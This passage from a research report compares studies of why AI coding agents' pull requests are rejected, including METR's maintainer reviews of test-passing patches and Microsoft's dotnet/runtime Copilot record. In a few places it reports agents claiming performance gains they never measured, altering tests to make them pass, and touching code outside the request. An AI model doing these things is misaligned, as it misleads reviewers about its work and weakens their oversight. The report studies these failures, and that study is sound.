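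The share of agent failures is between 35.7%, if none of the 117 unexplained closures was an agent failure, and 68.8%, if all of them were. Excluding these closures gives 126 of 236, or 53.4%, which is the best estimate only if failures are as common among unexplained closures as among explained ones.

The same calculation gives much wider ranges for Nakashima and colleagues' agent sample. Defective code could account for 1.1% to 70.1% of rejections, and wrong changes and breaches of convention for 6.8% to 75.8%, depending on why the 376 unexplained pull requests were closed. Peralta and colleagues' whole range for failures lies inside the range for defective code, so the two samples don't formally contradict each other. Among the explained cases, however, defects make up only 3.6% in Nakashima and colleagues' sample, while agent failures make up 53.4% in Peralta and colleagues' sample.

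These limits account for pull requests closed without a stated reason, but not for those whose reason was misidentified. The lower limit of 35.7% assumes that every observed failure led to the rejection, so the true share could be lower.

### Testing the effect of failed checks

Nakashima and colleagues looked for reasons in what people wrote and left test failures to future research. Peralta and colleagues also accepted a failed check as evidence. A pull request that fails its tests and closes without a comment would therefore be unexplained in the first study and an agent failure in the second. If this difference causes the disagreement, the second study should have fewer unexplained cases and more agent failures, while the share of all other reasons should be about the same.

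The agents need to be considered separately because Peralta and colleagues' sample contains far more rejected pull requests from Devin and Codex than from Claude Code. The last row of the table shows Nakashima and colleagues' rates recalculated for that mix of agents.

| Agent | Unexplained, Nakashima and colleagues | Unexplained, Peralta and colleagues | Defective code, Nakashima and colleagues | Agent failure, Peralta and colleagues |
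|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 82.6% | 35.4% | 0.0% | 47.8% |
| Cursor | 82.6% | 27.3% | 0.9% | 68.2% |
| Copilot | 80.7% | 36.8% | 2.8% | 33.3% |
| Devin | 49.5% | 30.7% | 0.9% | 24.2% |
| Claude Code | 49.5% | 37.5% | 0.9% | 12.5% |
| All, in the same mix | 67% | 33% | 1% | 36% |

The results closely match the prediction. With the same mix of agents, the share of unexplained rejections is 34 percentage points lower in Peralta and colleagues' sample, and the share of failures is 35 points higher. All other reasons make up 32% of rejections in one study and 31% in the other. The pattern also appears for each agent, although the second sample has only 8 rejections from Claude Code and 22 from Cursor.

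Another possible cause is how Peralta and colleagues selected their pull requests. They call the sample "human-reviewed" because they removed pull requests without any human comments. But that step removed only 1,249 of 11,048, and many of the rejections they then read still had no comments. The filter probably removed pull requests with comments only from bots, while keeping those with no comments at all. Even if the 15% of rejections it removed were all unexplained, putting them back would raise the unknown share only from 33% to about 43%, still far below 67%.

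Ehsani and colleagues' sample gives some further support. They too counted failed checks as a reason, and left 41% of cases unexplained. Moving the 99 cases they attributed to failed checks into the unexplained group would raise that share to 58% and cut the share attributed to defective code from 24% to 6%. Watanabe and colleagues relied on comments, as Nakashima and colleagues did. They left 64% of the rejected Claude Code pull requests unexplained and found one bug.

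The bug-fix samples show that the rule about checks is only part of the explanation. Abujadallah and colleagues read CI results as well as comments, but attributed only 21 of 306 rejections to CI failure and left 151 unexplained. Their exclusion of Codex doesn't account for this, because agent failures still make up 30% of Peralta and colleagues' sample when Codex is removed. Abujadallah and colleagues may have wanted clearer evidence that a failed check had contributed to the rejection. The comment they quote for CI failure, "build still fails", is from a person who had noticed the failure.

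Tracing linked bug reports, as Alam and colleagues did, also makes a large difference. Counting all their pull requests with failed tests as unexplained would raise their unexplained share from 14% to only 32%. Nakashima and colleagues found that another solution had replaced 9% of agent pull requests, while Alam and colleagues found 22% for bug fixes. If the 22% rate applied to both studies, about 70 of the 376 silent closures would belong in the "circumstances" category.

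A failed check is stronger evidence of why a pull request was closed if checks rarely fail on work that people accept. Ghaleb (2026), in *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, examined 99,930 automated runs on agent pull requests. About 75% of the runs succeeded, and projects merged roughly 70% of the pull requests. Some of the unsuccessful runs must have been early attempts that the agent later corrected. Still, failure is common enough that a pull request with a failed check will sometimes have been closed for another reason.

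The comment-based studies probably miss many defects, and the studies that count failed checks probably include some false ones. A maintainer who sees a failed test may feel no need to write "the tests fail", so defects are probably over-represented among silent closures. Even a long discussion may not reveal the reason for a closure. Peralta and colleagues describe a Copilot pull request to Aspire, Microsoft's toolkit for building applications from several connected services. It went through extensive discussion, several commits and repeated CI runs before somebody closed it unmerged. They give it as an example of how much the outcome alone leaves out.

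### Reviewers' help with merged pull requests

The visible help from reviewers that Peralta and colleagues found in 15.4% of merged pull requests was spread very unevenly across the agents.

| Agent | Merged | Agent revised after feedback | Reviewer added commits | Neither | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 167 | 0 | 1 | 165 | 1 |
| Devin | 107 | 14 | 11 | 74 | 8 |
| Copilot | 49 | 13 | 16 | 11 | 9 |
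| Cursor | 33 | 1 | 0 | 30 | 2 |
| Claude Code | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| All | 364 | 28 (7.7%) | 28 (7.7%) | 288 (79.1%) | 20 (5.5%) |

Overall, 79.1% of merged pull requests had no visible help, but this figure depends heavily on Codex. Without Codex, 62% had neither kind of help and 28% had one kind. Copilot and Devin account for 54 of the 56 helped cases. Projects that use them may review more strictly, as Peralta and colleagues suggest, but these two agents also do more of their work in public. A Codex user can ask for corrections in a private session before opening a pull request, which may then need none.

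A reviewer in primer/view_components, GitHub's library of interface components, corrected a Copilot pull request and merged it without asking the agent to try again. Such repairs mostly concerned tests, CI settings and conventions, so the agent had usually built something the project wanted but hadn't followed all of its practices. Conventions therefore matter more than their small share of rejections suggests, because a reviewer who wants the change can fix a broken convention in a few minutes.

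Reviewers' commits are only part of the human work. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) examined who wrote the commits in 3,940 merged pull requests from AIDev, leaving out Codex because it does not sign its commits. In 45.9% of them, at least one commit had no agent signature. In Peralta and colleagues' sample, excluding Codex, reviewers had added commits to 14% of pull requests. The larger figure also includes commits by the developer who started the agent, and possibly agent commits that had lost their signature. Many of the corrections probably came from that developer, who knew what the task was meant to achieve and could fix a misunderstanding without leaving a comment.

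## Maintainers judging agent patches that pass the tests

In March 2026 METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published an experiment that largely avoids the problem of unexplained rejections. Four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed agent-written patches (sets of code changes) that had already passed automated tests. They decided whether they would merge each patch and, if not, chose a main reason. METR concluded that roughly half of the patches were not good enough to merge.

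### How SWE-bench Verified grades a patch

The patches came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source Python projects. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the model receives the issue's description and the project's code from before the problem was fixed. It writes a patch, and an automated grader runs two sets of hidden tests on it. The "fail-to-pass" tests check that the problem is fixed, and the "pass-to-pass" tests check that everything else still works.

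For the calendar program that loses time zones, a fail-to-pass test might export an event and check that the time zone is included, while a pass-to-pass test might check that importing events still works. A patch that passes both could still crash on all-day events if no test exports one. The tests would also not detect that the agent had added a second date library.

The benchmark includes only issues for which the project merged a fix. Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the tasks are incorrect, ambiguous or impossible, so flaws in the tasks may prevent a model from getting a perfect score.

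### What METR asked the maintainers to do

Two of the maintainers work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx, and one on the testing tool pytest. Together they covered 95 of the 500 issues. Epoch AI had already run five models on these issues: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The maintainers reviewed 296 of the resulting patches. Apparently, 265 of these had passed the tests and 31 had failed, and METR used the failed ones only for a side check.

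METR uploaded each patch as a pull request to a private GitHub copy of the project, with the code in its historical state. The maintainers did not know who or what had written it. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly, and asked them to review as they normally would, with two exceptions. CI could not run on the old code, so METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had instructed the agents to write proper ones. METR had removed most of the agents' leftover debugging files by hand.

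The maintainers could accept a pull request or request changes, but could not close it for good. A negative decision therefore meant the patch needed revision. Some of these patches would probably have eventually been merged in a real project, so METR's figures are not directly comparable with the rejection rates from AIDev.

### Adjusting for strict maintainers

METR also had the maintainers review 47 patches by human developers. The projects had merged all of these patches years earlier, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Most of the rest were close to mergeable. On a scale of progress toward a mergeable pull request, from 0 to 100%, the human patches averaged about 90%.

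Maintainers accepted only 68% of the proven human patches, so METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers would accept a model's patches for 34% of the issues, its adjusted score would be 34 / 68, or 50%. The test score needs no adjustment because the human patches all pass the automated tests. If the same model passed the tests on 70% of the issues, the adjustment would reduce the gap between its test score and its acceptance rate from 36 points to 20.

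Dividing the agents' scores by the 68% baseline for human patches is a fair correction if maintainers are as likely to reject a good patch from an agent as from a person, and if they never accept a bad one. If they sometimes accept bad patches, the adjusted scores are too high. If they recognised some of the human patches and were lenient with them, the baseline is too high and the adjusted scores are too low.

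### The gap between tests and maintainers

After the adjustment, the models' average score from maintainers was 24.2 percentage points below their average score from the tests, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. In both calculations, METR assumed that maintainers would have rejected any patch that failed the tests.

Those two averages imply that maintainers accepted about 40% of the agent patches that had passed the tests, which is a little under 60% of the acceptance rate for human patches. The share that was not mergeable is therefore about 60%, or a little over 40% after adjusting for the human rate. METR's "roughly half" loosely summarizes the adjusted figure. The software-engineering site LeadDev reported between half and two-thirds, depending on the model, which fits the unadjusted figures.

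METR's margins of error leave out the uncertainty in the 68% baseline, which comes from only 47 patches. Sampling error alone could put the true baseline anywhere from about 54% to 80%, which would put the average gap between about 15 and 29 points.

The table shows how many patches from each model passed the tests, with their share of the 95 issues calculated from the counts. The last two columns give METR's estimates of each model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for a task that the model would complete half the time.

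| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Share of 95 issues | Time horizon by the tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 32% | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 54% | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 4 Opus | 60 | 63% | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 64% | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 63 | 66% | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

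The time horizons are rough, because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length and METR had to extrapolate beyond them. They still show how much the choice of judge matters for GPT-5, which nearly matched the best Claude model on the tests but did no better than the oldest Claude model under maintainer review.

The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Only one person reviewed the pytest patches, so it's unclear whether the larger gap there reflects the project's standards or that reviewer's.

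### The reasons maintainers gave

Maintainers who requested changes chose one of three main reasons. METR added an "other" category for cases with no documented reason.

| METR's reason | What it covers | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality | The patch does not correctly resolve the issue, or has bugs | Defective code |
| Breaks other code | The patch touches unrelated code and breaks it | Defective code |
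| Code quality | The code is verbose or does not follow the project's standards | Project conventions |
| Other | No documented reason | No stated reason |

METR charts each model's shares and describes how they changed from one model to the next. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional failures in patches that had passed. With Claude 4 Opus, the share of mergeable patches barely rose, but many patches that would previously have failed the tests now had only quality problems. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mostly improved on quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Claude models.

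The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the negative decisions to functional failures. All these patches had passed the tests, so the maintainers must have noticed faults that the tests did not cover. A patch that solved an entirely different problem would have failed the fail-to-pass tests, so these faults are more likely to be partial fixes and bugs on unusual inputs. Some could still be misreadings, as when an agent reads an issue too narrowly and fixes only the example in it.

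"Breaks other code" is also a mixed category. The breakage is a defect, but METR's definition requires the patch to have touched unrelated code, so the agent may also have overreached. Verbose code could similarly count as doing more than anyone asked. The three labels don't precisely separate broken code from misread intent.

Conventions matter far more here than in the hand-coded samples from AIDev, where breaches accounted for at most a few percent of explained bug-fix rejections. This is probably because people could repair and merge many of the Claude Code pull requests, while METR's maintainers could not do this and had to record a breach as a reason for not merging yet.

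### What the tasks leave out

The maintainers in METR's experiment had little reason to reject a change as unwanted, because their projects had already accepted a fix for every issue. The experiment therefore does not measure how often agents propose work that a project does not want, or how often circumstances prevent a merge, such as a colleague solving the problem first or a pull request going a month without a response. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) introduces a benchmark for one of these missing situations, in which an agent has to notice that the issue it received is already resolved.

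The tasks were also small. The human patches changed about 17 lines on average, which leaves limited room for disagreement over design or scope. In an earlier and much smaller comparison, METR's own staff reviewed an agent's work on tasks where the human changes averaged more than 500 lines.

Conventions are probably undercounted as well, because METR excused missing tests and removed debugging files before the review.

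### Objections and METR's replies

The agents had one attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually respond to a reviewer. The human patches in the baseline were final versions that had already been through the projects' own review. METR acknowledges that it is not comparing agents and people under equal conditions. It thinks better prompting probably could resolve many of the quality problems, and it does not claim that the models were incapable of producing mergeable work.

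METR's averages of the maintainers' progress ratings imply that just under 60% of the agent patches that passed the tests were at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, compared with about 85% of the human patches. Roughly a fifth of the agent patches were therefore close to acceptable but not accepted, and one round of comments might have been enough to fix those. About two-fifths needed more work.

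Four maintainers from three projects are a small sample. METR points out that the models' test scores on these 95 issues were close to their scores on all 500, so the issues were not unusually hard, but this doesn't show that maintainers of the other nine projects are equally strict. METR also calculated its standard errors by resampling patches, not maintainers, so the 2.7-point standard error understates the uncertainty about how other maintainers would have judged the patches.

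Blinding was imperfect too. METR acknowledges that maintainers might have remembered a human patch that the project had merged, or recognised an agent's habits. It did test whether their judgement shifted as they reviewed patches for the same issue from different models. Each further round of reviews was associated with a 1.6-point higher probability of acceptance, which could easily be due to chance.

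Some patches that failed the tests may have been good. OpenAI has warned that tests taken from pull requests can be too strict because they were written to check one particular solution. In a side check of 27 issues, METR found only one where the tests had failed a patch that a maintainer would accept. METR did not choose those patches at random, but applying that rate to all the failures would raise the maintainers' acceptance rate by less than two percentage points.

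The age of the agents is the hardest limitation to assess, and the newest model METR tested dates from September 2025. METR found weak evidence that the gap between test scores and maintainers' scores was widening. Maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When the analysis includes only models that led the field at their release, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. The Decoder reports that Joel Becker, one of the researchers, said AI capabilities are doubling every three to six months, so even large gaps close quickly.

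### Tests of newer agents

Studies of newer models in 2026 have mostly used criteria fixed in advance instead of maintainers' live decisions. They show whether the gap persists, but don't update METR's 24-point figure.

*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) examined one possible quality problem, unnecessary code, in 6,728 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The patches came from 18 recent models, which solved between 64.0% and 89.4% of the tasks they attempted, so most of these agents did better on the tests than any in METR's experiment. The researchers removed each block of changed code in turn and counted it as unneeded if the tests still passed.

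The typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developers, but most of the extra edits were tests and documentation. On average, 88.7% of the code blocks in an agent patch were needed, compared with 86.4% in a human patch. When the researchers also counted a block as needed if it matched the behaviour of the human patch, the agents scored 4.5 points lower than the humans, but that standard favours the human patches because they define it. The difference is small under either standard, so a large patch is poor evidence that a recent agent has written unnecessary code.

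Debugging leftovers, which METR had deleted by hand, had almost disappeared from the newer agents' patches. But when Goel and colleagues asked agents to audit their own patches for unneeded code, the agents found only 35.5% of it, and about a third of what they flagged was needed. An agent's audit of its own patch is therefore a weak substitute for a reviewer's comments. The study doesn't cover naming, design or whether patches reuse existing functions, and a maintainer might also object on those grounds.

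FrontierCode, a benchmark from Devin's maker, Cognition, covers more of these concerns. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report that more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. For every task, the maintainer listed "blockers", or faults that would stop a merge. These can include changing files the agent was not allowed to change, so the benchmark measures overreach against the actual request. Researchers could rarely do this with AIDev. Tests, automatic rules and a language model then grade the patches.

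In one task, the agent had to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a C++ project. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and the old method for the rest. The program's output was correct, but the patch failed a blocker because the two methods could produce different output if somebody later changed the function. No test of the current behaviour would detect this design flaw.

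In June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 led with scores of 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8% on a harder set, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). The share of mergeable patches is at least as high as the score, because a patch that fails any blocker scores zero and one that clears them all can still lose marks for style.

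Maintainers may also be stricter when they write criteria than when they review. In 80% of the tasks in the October version, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, often because closer inspection revealed overlooked cases. Cognition keeps the tasks private, and an outside assessment of an intermediate version, Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, rates it "Not enough info".

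The October version puts more weight on what Cognition calls thoroughness. For example, if a request mentions a bug in one part of the program and the same bug exists in a parallel part, the agent should fix both. An agent that fixes only the reported bug has followed its instructions but missed what the user wanted. In another project, a maintainer might see the second fix as unrequested. An agent has to judge from the code and the request which kind of project it is working in, and it can't determine that through more testing alone.

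*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) also uses blockers, in 100 tasks from 87 projects. The typical request is 148 words long, and the typical model solution changes 471 lines, far more than in METR's experiment. With partial credit, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%. On 80 tasks, no model earned full marks in all five attempts. Pigott chose tasks that were difficult for current models, so the scores understate how agents would do on ordinary requests.

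Epoch AI has compared models with the standard it expects of its own employees, on work that includes research planning and graphic design as well as coding. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) summarises the October 2026 round, in which the leading models met 65% of the criteria on average. The researchers write that if a person had submitted this work, every task would have been rejected or sent back. The models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on open-ended ones, so the result may overstate the problem for bug fixes like those in METR's experiment.

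Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the employee standard. Models can still meet it on individual tasks. Before publishing the October results, Epoch AI dropped a basic charting task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch AI's staff now partly automate that step.

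## Agent pull requests inside companies: dotnet/runtime and private repositories

The maintainers in METR's experiment reviewed fixes for problems that their projects had already decided to solve. A company team is in a similar position when it gives its own tasks to an agent and reviews the results. If the team closes a pull request, the agent may have done the job badly, or the team may have discovered that it didn't want what it had asked for, but the reason can't be that a stranger submitted the request without knowing the project.

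Few companies publish detailed records of agent pull requests. The fullest record comes from dotnet/runtime, an open repository run by a Microsoft team that contains the core of .NET, a platform for building and running programs. *Ten Months with Copilot Coding Agent in dotnet/runtime* (Toub, 2026), a post on Microsoft's developer blog, counts 878 pull requests that GitHub's Copilot agent opened there between 19 May 2025 and 22 March 2026. Someone with maintainer rights requested each one. Toub, who works on .NET at Microsoft, and one colleague started about 28% of them and wrote 36% of the human comments on them, so the people who assigned the work overlapped heavily with those who reviewed it.

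### Two merge rates from the same record

The team merged 535 of the 878 pull requests, or 60.9%. Toub reports a success rate of 67.9%, which excludes the 90 pull requests that were still open and is therefore 535 divided by the 788 that the team had merged or closed. The last column of the table, calculated from the published counts, includes the open pull requests.

| Author | Opened | Merged | Closed unmerged | Open | Merged, of those decided | Merged, of all opened |
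|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 878 | 535 | 253 | 90 | 67.9% | 60.9% |
| Microsoft staff | 3,082 | 2,556 | 377 | 149 | 87.1% | 82.9% |
| Outside contributors | 1,411 | 1,029 | 262 | 120 | 79.7% | 72.9% |
| Other bots | 810 | 666 | 109 | 35 | 85.9% | 82.2% |

Copilot's final merge rate in dotnet/runtime will be between 60.9% and 71.2%, depending on how many of the 90 open pull requests are merged. Copilot opened 54 of them in March 2026, so most had not been waiting long. Excluding open pull requests, its merge rate was 67.9%. Nakashima and colleagues found a rate of 55.0% for Copilot by the same method across the open-source projects in AIDev.

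Copilot's merge rate is 19 percentage points lower than that of Microsoft's own staff, even though the staff kept more of the complex work for themselves. Part of the gap exists because Copilot's abandoned attempts stay in the record, while people's may not. Copilot changed no lines in 59 of its 878 pull requests, usually because somebody dropped the task before Copilot began coding or because the problem no longer existed. The team had closed 56 of these and merged none. Without them, Copilot's merge rate is 73.1%.

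The team later reverted 3 of the 535 merged agent pull requests (0.6%) and 33 of 4,251 others (0.8%). There were too few reverts to establish that the agent's code was as reliable as everyone else's, but the rates give no sign that the team was merging obviously broken work.

### Merge rates by task and size

| Task | Pull requests | Merged, of those decided |
|---|---|---|
| Removal and cleanup | 77 | 84.7% |
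| Testing | 99 | 75.6% |
| Restructuring | 86 | 69.7% |
| Bug fixes | 317 | 69.4% |
| Documentation | 52 | 68.1% |
| Updates and upgrades | 44 | 67.4% |
| New features | 131 | 64.5% |
| Performance | 46 | 54.5% |
| Other | 26 | 11.5% |

Removal and cleanup pull requests have the highest merge rate among the named tasks, and performance pull requests have the lowest. Removing obsolete code leaves little room for misunderstanding because the request more or less specifies the result. The merge rate for features is only five percentage points below the rate for bug fixes. With 131 features, chance could easily produce that gap, so it only weakly supports the expectation that features cause more disputes.

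The low merge rate for performance work may partly reflect a stricter test. Copilot sometimes claimed that a change doubled a program's speed without having measured it, and the team requires benchmark results before merging performance work from anyone. In AIDev, Qi and colleagues found merged performance fixes that brought no significant gain. The dotnet team later wrote instructions that let Copilot request measurements from an existing benchmarking bot. In one case the results were disappointing, and Copilot investigated and found that its approach was flawed. The team eventually closed that pull request, which lowered the merge rate even though the check had worked.

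Size had a less regular relationship with merging. The table leaves out pull requests with no changed lines, and its counts are calculated from the published rates.

| Lines changed | Merged | Closed unmerged | Merge rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 128 | 32 | 80.0% |
| 11–50 | 150 | 45 | 76.9% |
| 51–100 | 78 | 26 | 75.0% |
| 101–500 | 126 | 71 | 64.0% |
| 501–1,000 | 30 | 14 | 68.2% |
| More than 1,000 | 23 | 9 | 71.9% |

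Toub attributes the recovery among the largest changes to carefully scoped mechanical tasks. For example, the team no longer built its code for old versions of .NET, so Toub asked Copilot to remove version checks that had become pointless. The result changed 112 files and removed 2,404 lines, all within the scope of the request. Copilot searched only part of the repository at first, and Toub had to tell it to search the rest. The last row contains only 32 pull requests, so the recovery could also be due to chance.

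### Setup, instructions and the rise in merge rates

The team started using Copilot on the day GitHub announced the agent, without preparing the repository. Copilot had no instructions for building the code, and a firewall stopped it from downloading the packages the build needed, so it was submitting code it couldn't compile or test. Outsiders mocked the results on social media and in the pull requests, one of which drew more than a hundred comments before the team locked the discussion.

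Later in May 2025, the team opened the firewall to the necessary package sources and added a file named copilot-instructions.md. Toub reports that 38.1% of pull requests from before the first setup changes were merged, compared with 69% of those after. The earlier figure must come from about 21 pull requests, since Copilot opened only 24 in all of May and 8 of 21 is 38.1%. Even with so few pull requests, a 31-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

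The instructions grew over the following months. They now specify which build commands to run and in what order, and they record testing habits that a newcomer would not guess. For instance, tests should not check the exact wording of an error message, because the wording changes with the user's language. Another instruction discourages InternalsVisibleTo, a setting that exposes a library's private code to its tests. Copilot kept using it, which was reasonable for testing but made later redesigns harder for the team. The file also includes a note that the agent is running on Linux and can't compile Windows-only code.

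These are mostly project conventions that a task description omits. Toub reports that after the team added the rule, the agent used InternalsVisibleTo much less and reviewers had to delete or rewrite fewer tests, but he gives no counts for either.

The merge rate was 41.7% in the first month and about 71% in the most recent quarter. The table groups the months, and its counts are calculated from the published monthly and cumulative rates.

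| Period | Decided | Merged | Merge rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 24 | 10 | 41.7% |
| June to October 2025 | 172 | 106 | 61.6% |
| November 2025 to March 2026 | 592 | 419 | 70.8% |

The initial setup can't account for the whole rise, because the rate increased by another nine points after October. By then, users could choose among newer models, and Copilot no longer ran out of time during long builds. The team had also learned which tasks to avoid, including many that required Windows or open-ended design. The rate for June to October may also be unusually low because of one batch of work in October, when the rate was 58.8%. Toub started 48 of that month's 86 pull requests, more than 20 of them from a phone within an hour.

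Toub concludes that preparation matters more than the model. The early jump supports this, since it closely followed the setup changes, but the instructions and the firewall changed at about the same time. An agent that can't download its tools will fail even if the conventions are well explained. The record doesn't separate the effects of better instructions, better models and easier tasks on the later rise. Personal skill at using the agent seems to have mattered little, since the ten heaviest users had a combined merge rate of 69.2% and the other 60 had 66.1%.

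A fairer test would compare similar tasks with and without the instruction file, using the same model and firewall settings. Arabat and Sayagh compared projects before and after they added such files and found rises in some and falls in others, so dotnet/runtime may be a favourable case. Its build is unusually complicated, which leaves more for instructions to explain.

The team has since written instructions for reviewing as well as coding. Those published in dotnet/runtime for AI reviewers draw on more than 43,000 maintainer comments from over 6,600 pull requests. The reviewing agent is supposed to question whether the whole pull request is worthwhile and to verify the claims in its description and linked issues. Ordinary tests can't catch a working change that the project doesn't need, but an agent following these instructions might.

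### How much people revised the agent's work

People added commits to 280 of the 535 merged agent pull requests (52.3%), while someone other than the author added commits to 10.3% of merged pull requests by human authors. Peralta and colleagues found that reviewers visibly helped with a similar share of merged Copilot pull requests in open-source projects, counting cases where Copilot revised its own work after feedback.

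The merge rate was 86.2% when people had added commits and 55.1% when they had not. Maintainers have little reason to repair a change they have decided against, so their commits are partly a sign that they already wanted it. The 31-point difference therefore doesn't show how much human commits raised the rate.

Toub also counted the commits made after the first human comment on 529 merged pull requests with complete histories. Of these, 158 (29.9%) had no further commits, 177 had one to three, 150 had four to ten, and 44 had more than ten. Copilot wrote 1,332 of these later commits and people wrote 838. About 70% of these pull requests were therefore revised after the first human comment, which a merge rate does not measure.

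The median merged agent pull request had 10 comments, compared with 7 for a human one, including comments by bots and Copilot. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, classified the 5,083 comments that people wrote on merged agent pull requests. It labelled 45.3% as specific code suggestions, 4.6% as requests to fix failures, 2.0% as comments on style and 1.8% as questions about the overall approach. Toub takes the small share of questions about approach as a sign that Copilot generally understood what people wanted in the tasks it completed.

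That conclusion is reasonable for merged pull requests, but it leaves out the rest, where serious misunderstandings were more likely. Some breaches of convention were also filed under other labels. In one comment filed under code suggestions, a reviewer told Copilot to use the project's own helper for raising errors instead of writing the step by hand, though the code may have worked already. Microsoft (2025) likewise warns about missing documentation and inconsistent style in its October advice on reviewing such work, and tells reviewers to expect more rounds of feedback.

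When Copilot misjudged the scope of a task, it often did too little. Requests to extend the work made up 2.4% of people's comments. In one pull request, the team asked for tests that would run as close to 100% of a cryptography library's code as possible. Copilot's first attempt reached 71.8%. After four more requests, one of which set a target of 90%, it reached 75.1%. The tests were not necessarily defective, but they covered much less of the library than the team had asked for.

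Sometimes Copilot's fix missed part of a problem that the request hadn't mentioned. A developer reported that a text-decoding function wrongly rejected certain inputs when the space for the result was small. Copilot fixed the reported case, and the team merged the fix. The developer then noticed variations of the same problem, reopened the issue and wrote another pull request. Copilot's fix was correct and stayed in place, but it covered only part of the problem. Its pull request still counts as a success in the merge rate.

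### Closed pull requests in detail

A Copilot pull request from May 2025 addressed a symptom of a bug rather than its cause. The team had asked Copilot to fix a crash in the code that searches text for patterns. With one unusual pattern, the program read past the end of the text instead of reporting that it had found no match. LeadDev's *Is GitHub's coding agent your newest junior dev?* (2025) recounts that Copilot added a check that stopped the program at the end of the text. The maintainers asked why the program had read that far. Copilot offered an explanation but didn't act on it, and its tests caused further problems.

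The team closed the pull request after Copilot failed to get access to the components it needed for building and testing. That stated reason concerns Copilot's circumstances, but the patch was also defective because it left the underlying fault in place. This defect could also be described as Copilot reading the bug report too narrowly.

In October 2025 Copilot worked on an issue proposing that .NET reject certain odd search patterns as invalid. It made the change cleanly, but had to alter existing tests to get them to pass. When Toub read those alterations, he saw that the tests reflected a deliberate decision to accept the patterns, and he closed both the pull request and the issue. The change was unwanted, but Copilot had implemented the issue as written, and the mistake was in the issue itself.

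Another October task was to use Windows' built-in cryptography for an internal function. Copilot's first version had tangled conditional code, and reviewers needed several rounds to get it to put the code for different platforms in separate files. The change also made some compiled programs larger. The team closed the pull request after more than 20 commits. The rejection fits best under project conventions, a category that includes design.

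The team counts some closures as useful exploration. For example, Copilot wrote hundreds of lines to try out a proposed text-search strategy, and measurements showed the strategy wasn't worth adding. In the description of another experiment, Copilot warned against merging the code. These closures belong under "circumstances", along with other experiments.

### All 253 closures

Claude Opus 4.6 also assigned a reason to every closed pull request. The table sorts its categories into the five groups.

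| Group | Categories, with their counts | Closures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumstances | Abandoned or automatically closed draft 112, superseded 32, valuable exploration 20, CI or infrastructure 7, already addressed 6, duplicate 5 | 182 | 72% |
| Defective code | Wrong approach 41, too complex for Copilot 10 | 51 | 20% |
| Wrong or unrequested change | Design rejected 20 | 20 | 8% |
| Project conventions | None | 0 | 0% |
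| No stated reason | None | 0 | 0% |

Excluding closures due to circumstances, defective code accounts for 51 of 71 closures (72%). Those 51 include 41 labeled "wrong approach", which Toub defines as technically incorrect or unsalvageable work. A model could easily give the same label to a working change with an unsuitable design. If all 41 were working changes, defective code would account for only 14% of closures. Toub warns that AI-generated categories are subjective and reports no human check of these.

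Toub's explanation of the 112 abandoned drafts is also doubtful. He says Copilot delivered the work and nobody reviewed it within 30 days, and he blames the team's management of its backlog. But 56 of the 253 closed pull requests contained no changed lines, and many of those are probably among the 112. Maintainers may also have looked at some poor drafts and let them expire without commenting.

Toub adds to the 535 merges 46 pull requests that were closed after exploration, because the design was rejected, or because the problem was already solved, and calculates that 73.7% of decided pull requests delivered value. Learning that a feature is a bad idea can be worth an agent's time, but it can also take a lot of work. One such pull request took 55 commits and 81 review comments before the team decided against the feature. Toub doesn't make the same adjustment for human pull requests, so the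 73.7% isn't comparable with the 87.1% for Microsoft staff.

### Atlassian's HULA in 2024

Private repositories offer much less evidence. *Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents* (Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit and colleagues, 2024) is an early exception. It covers Atlassian engineers' use of HULA, an agent built on GPT-4, from July to September 2024. HULA proposed a plan for an issue in Jira, Atlassian's task tracker, and wrote code once the engineer approved the plan. The engineer could then open a pull request for colleagues to review.

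| Stage | Issues | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer tried HULA | 663 | |
| HULA produced a plan | 527 | 79% |
| Engineer approved the plan | 433 | 82% |
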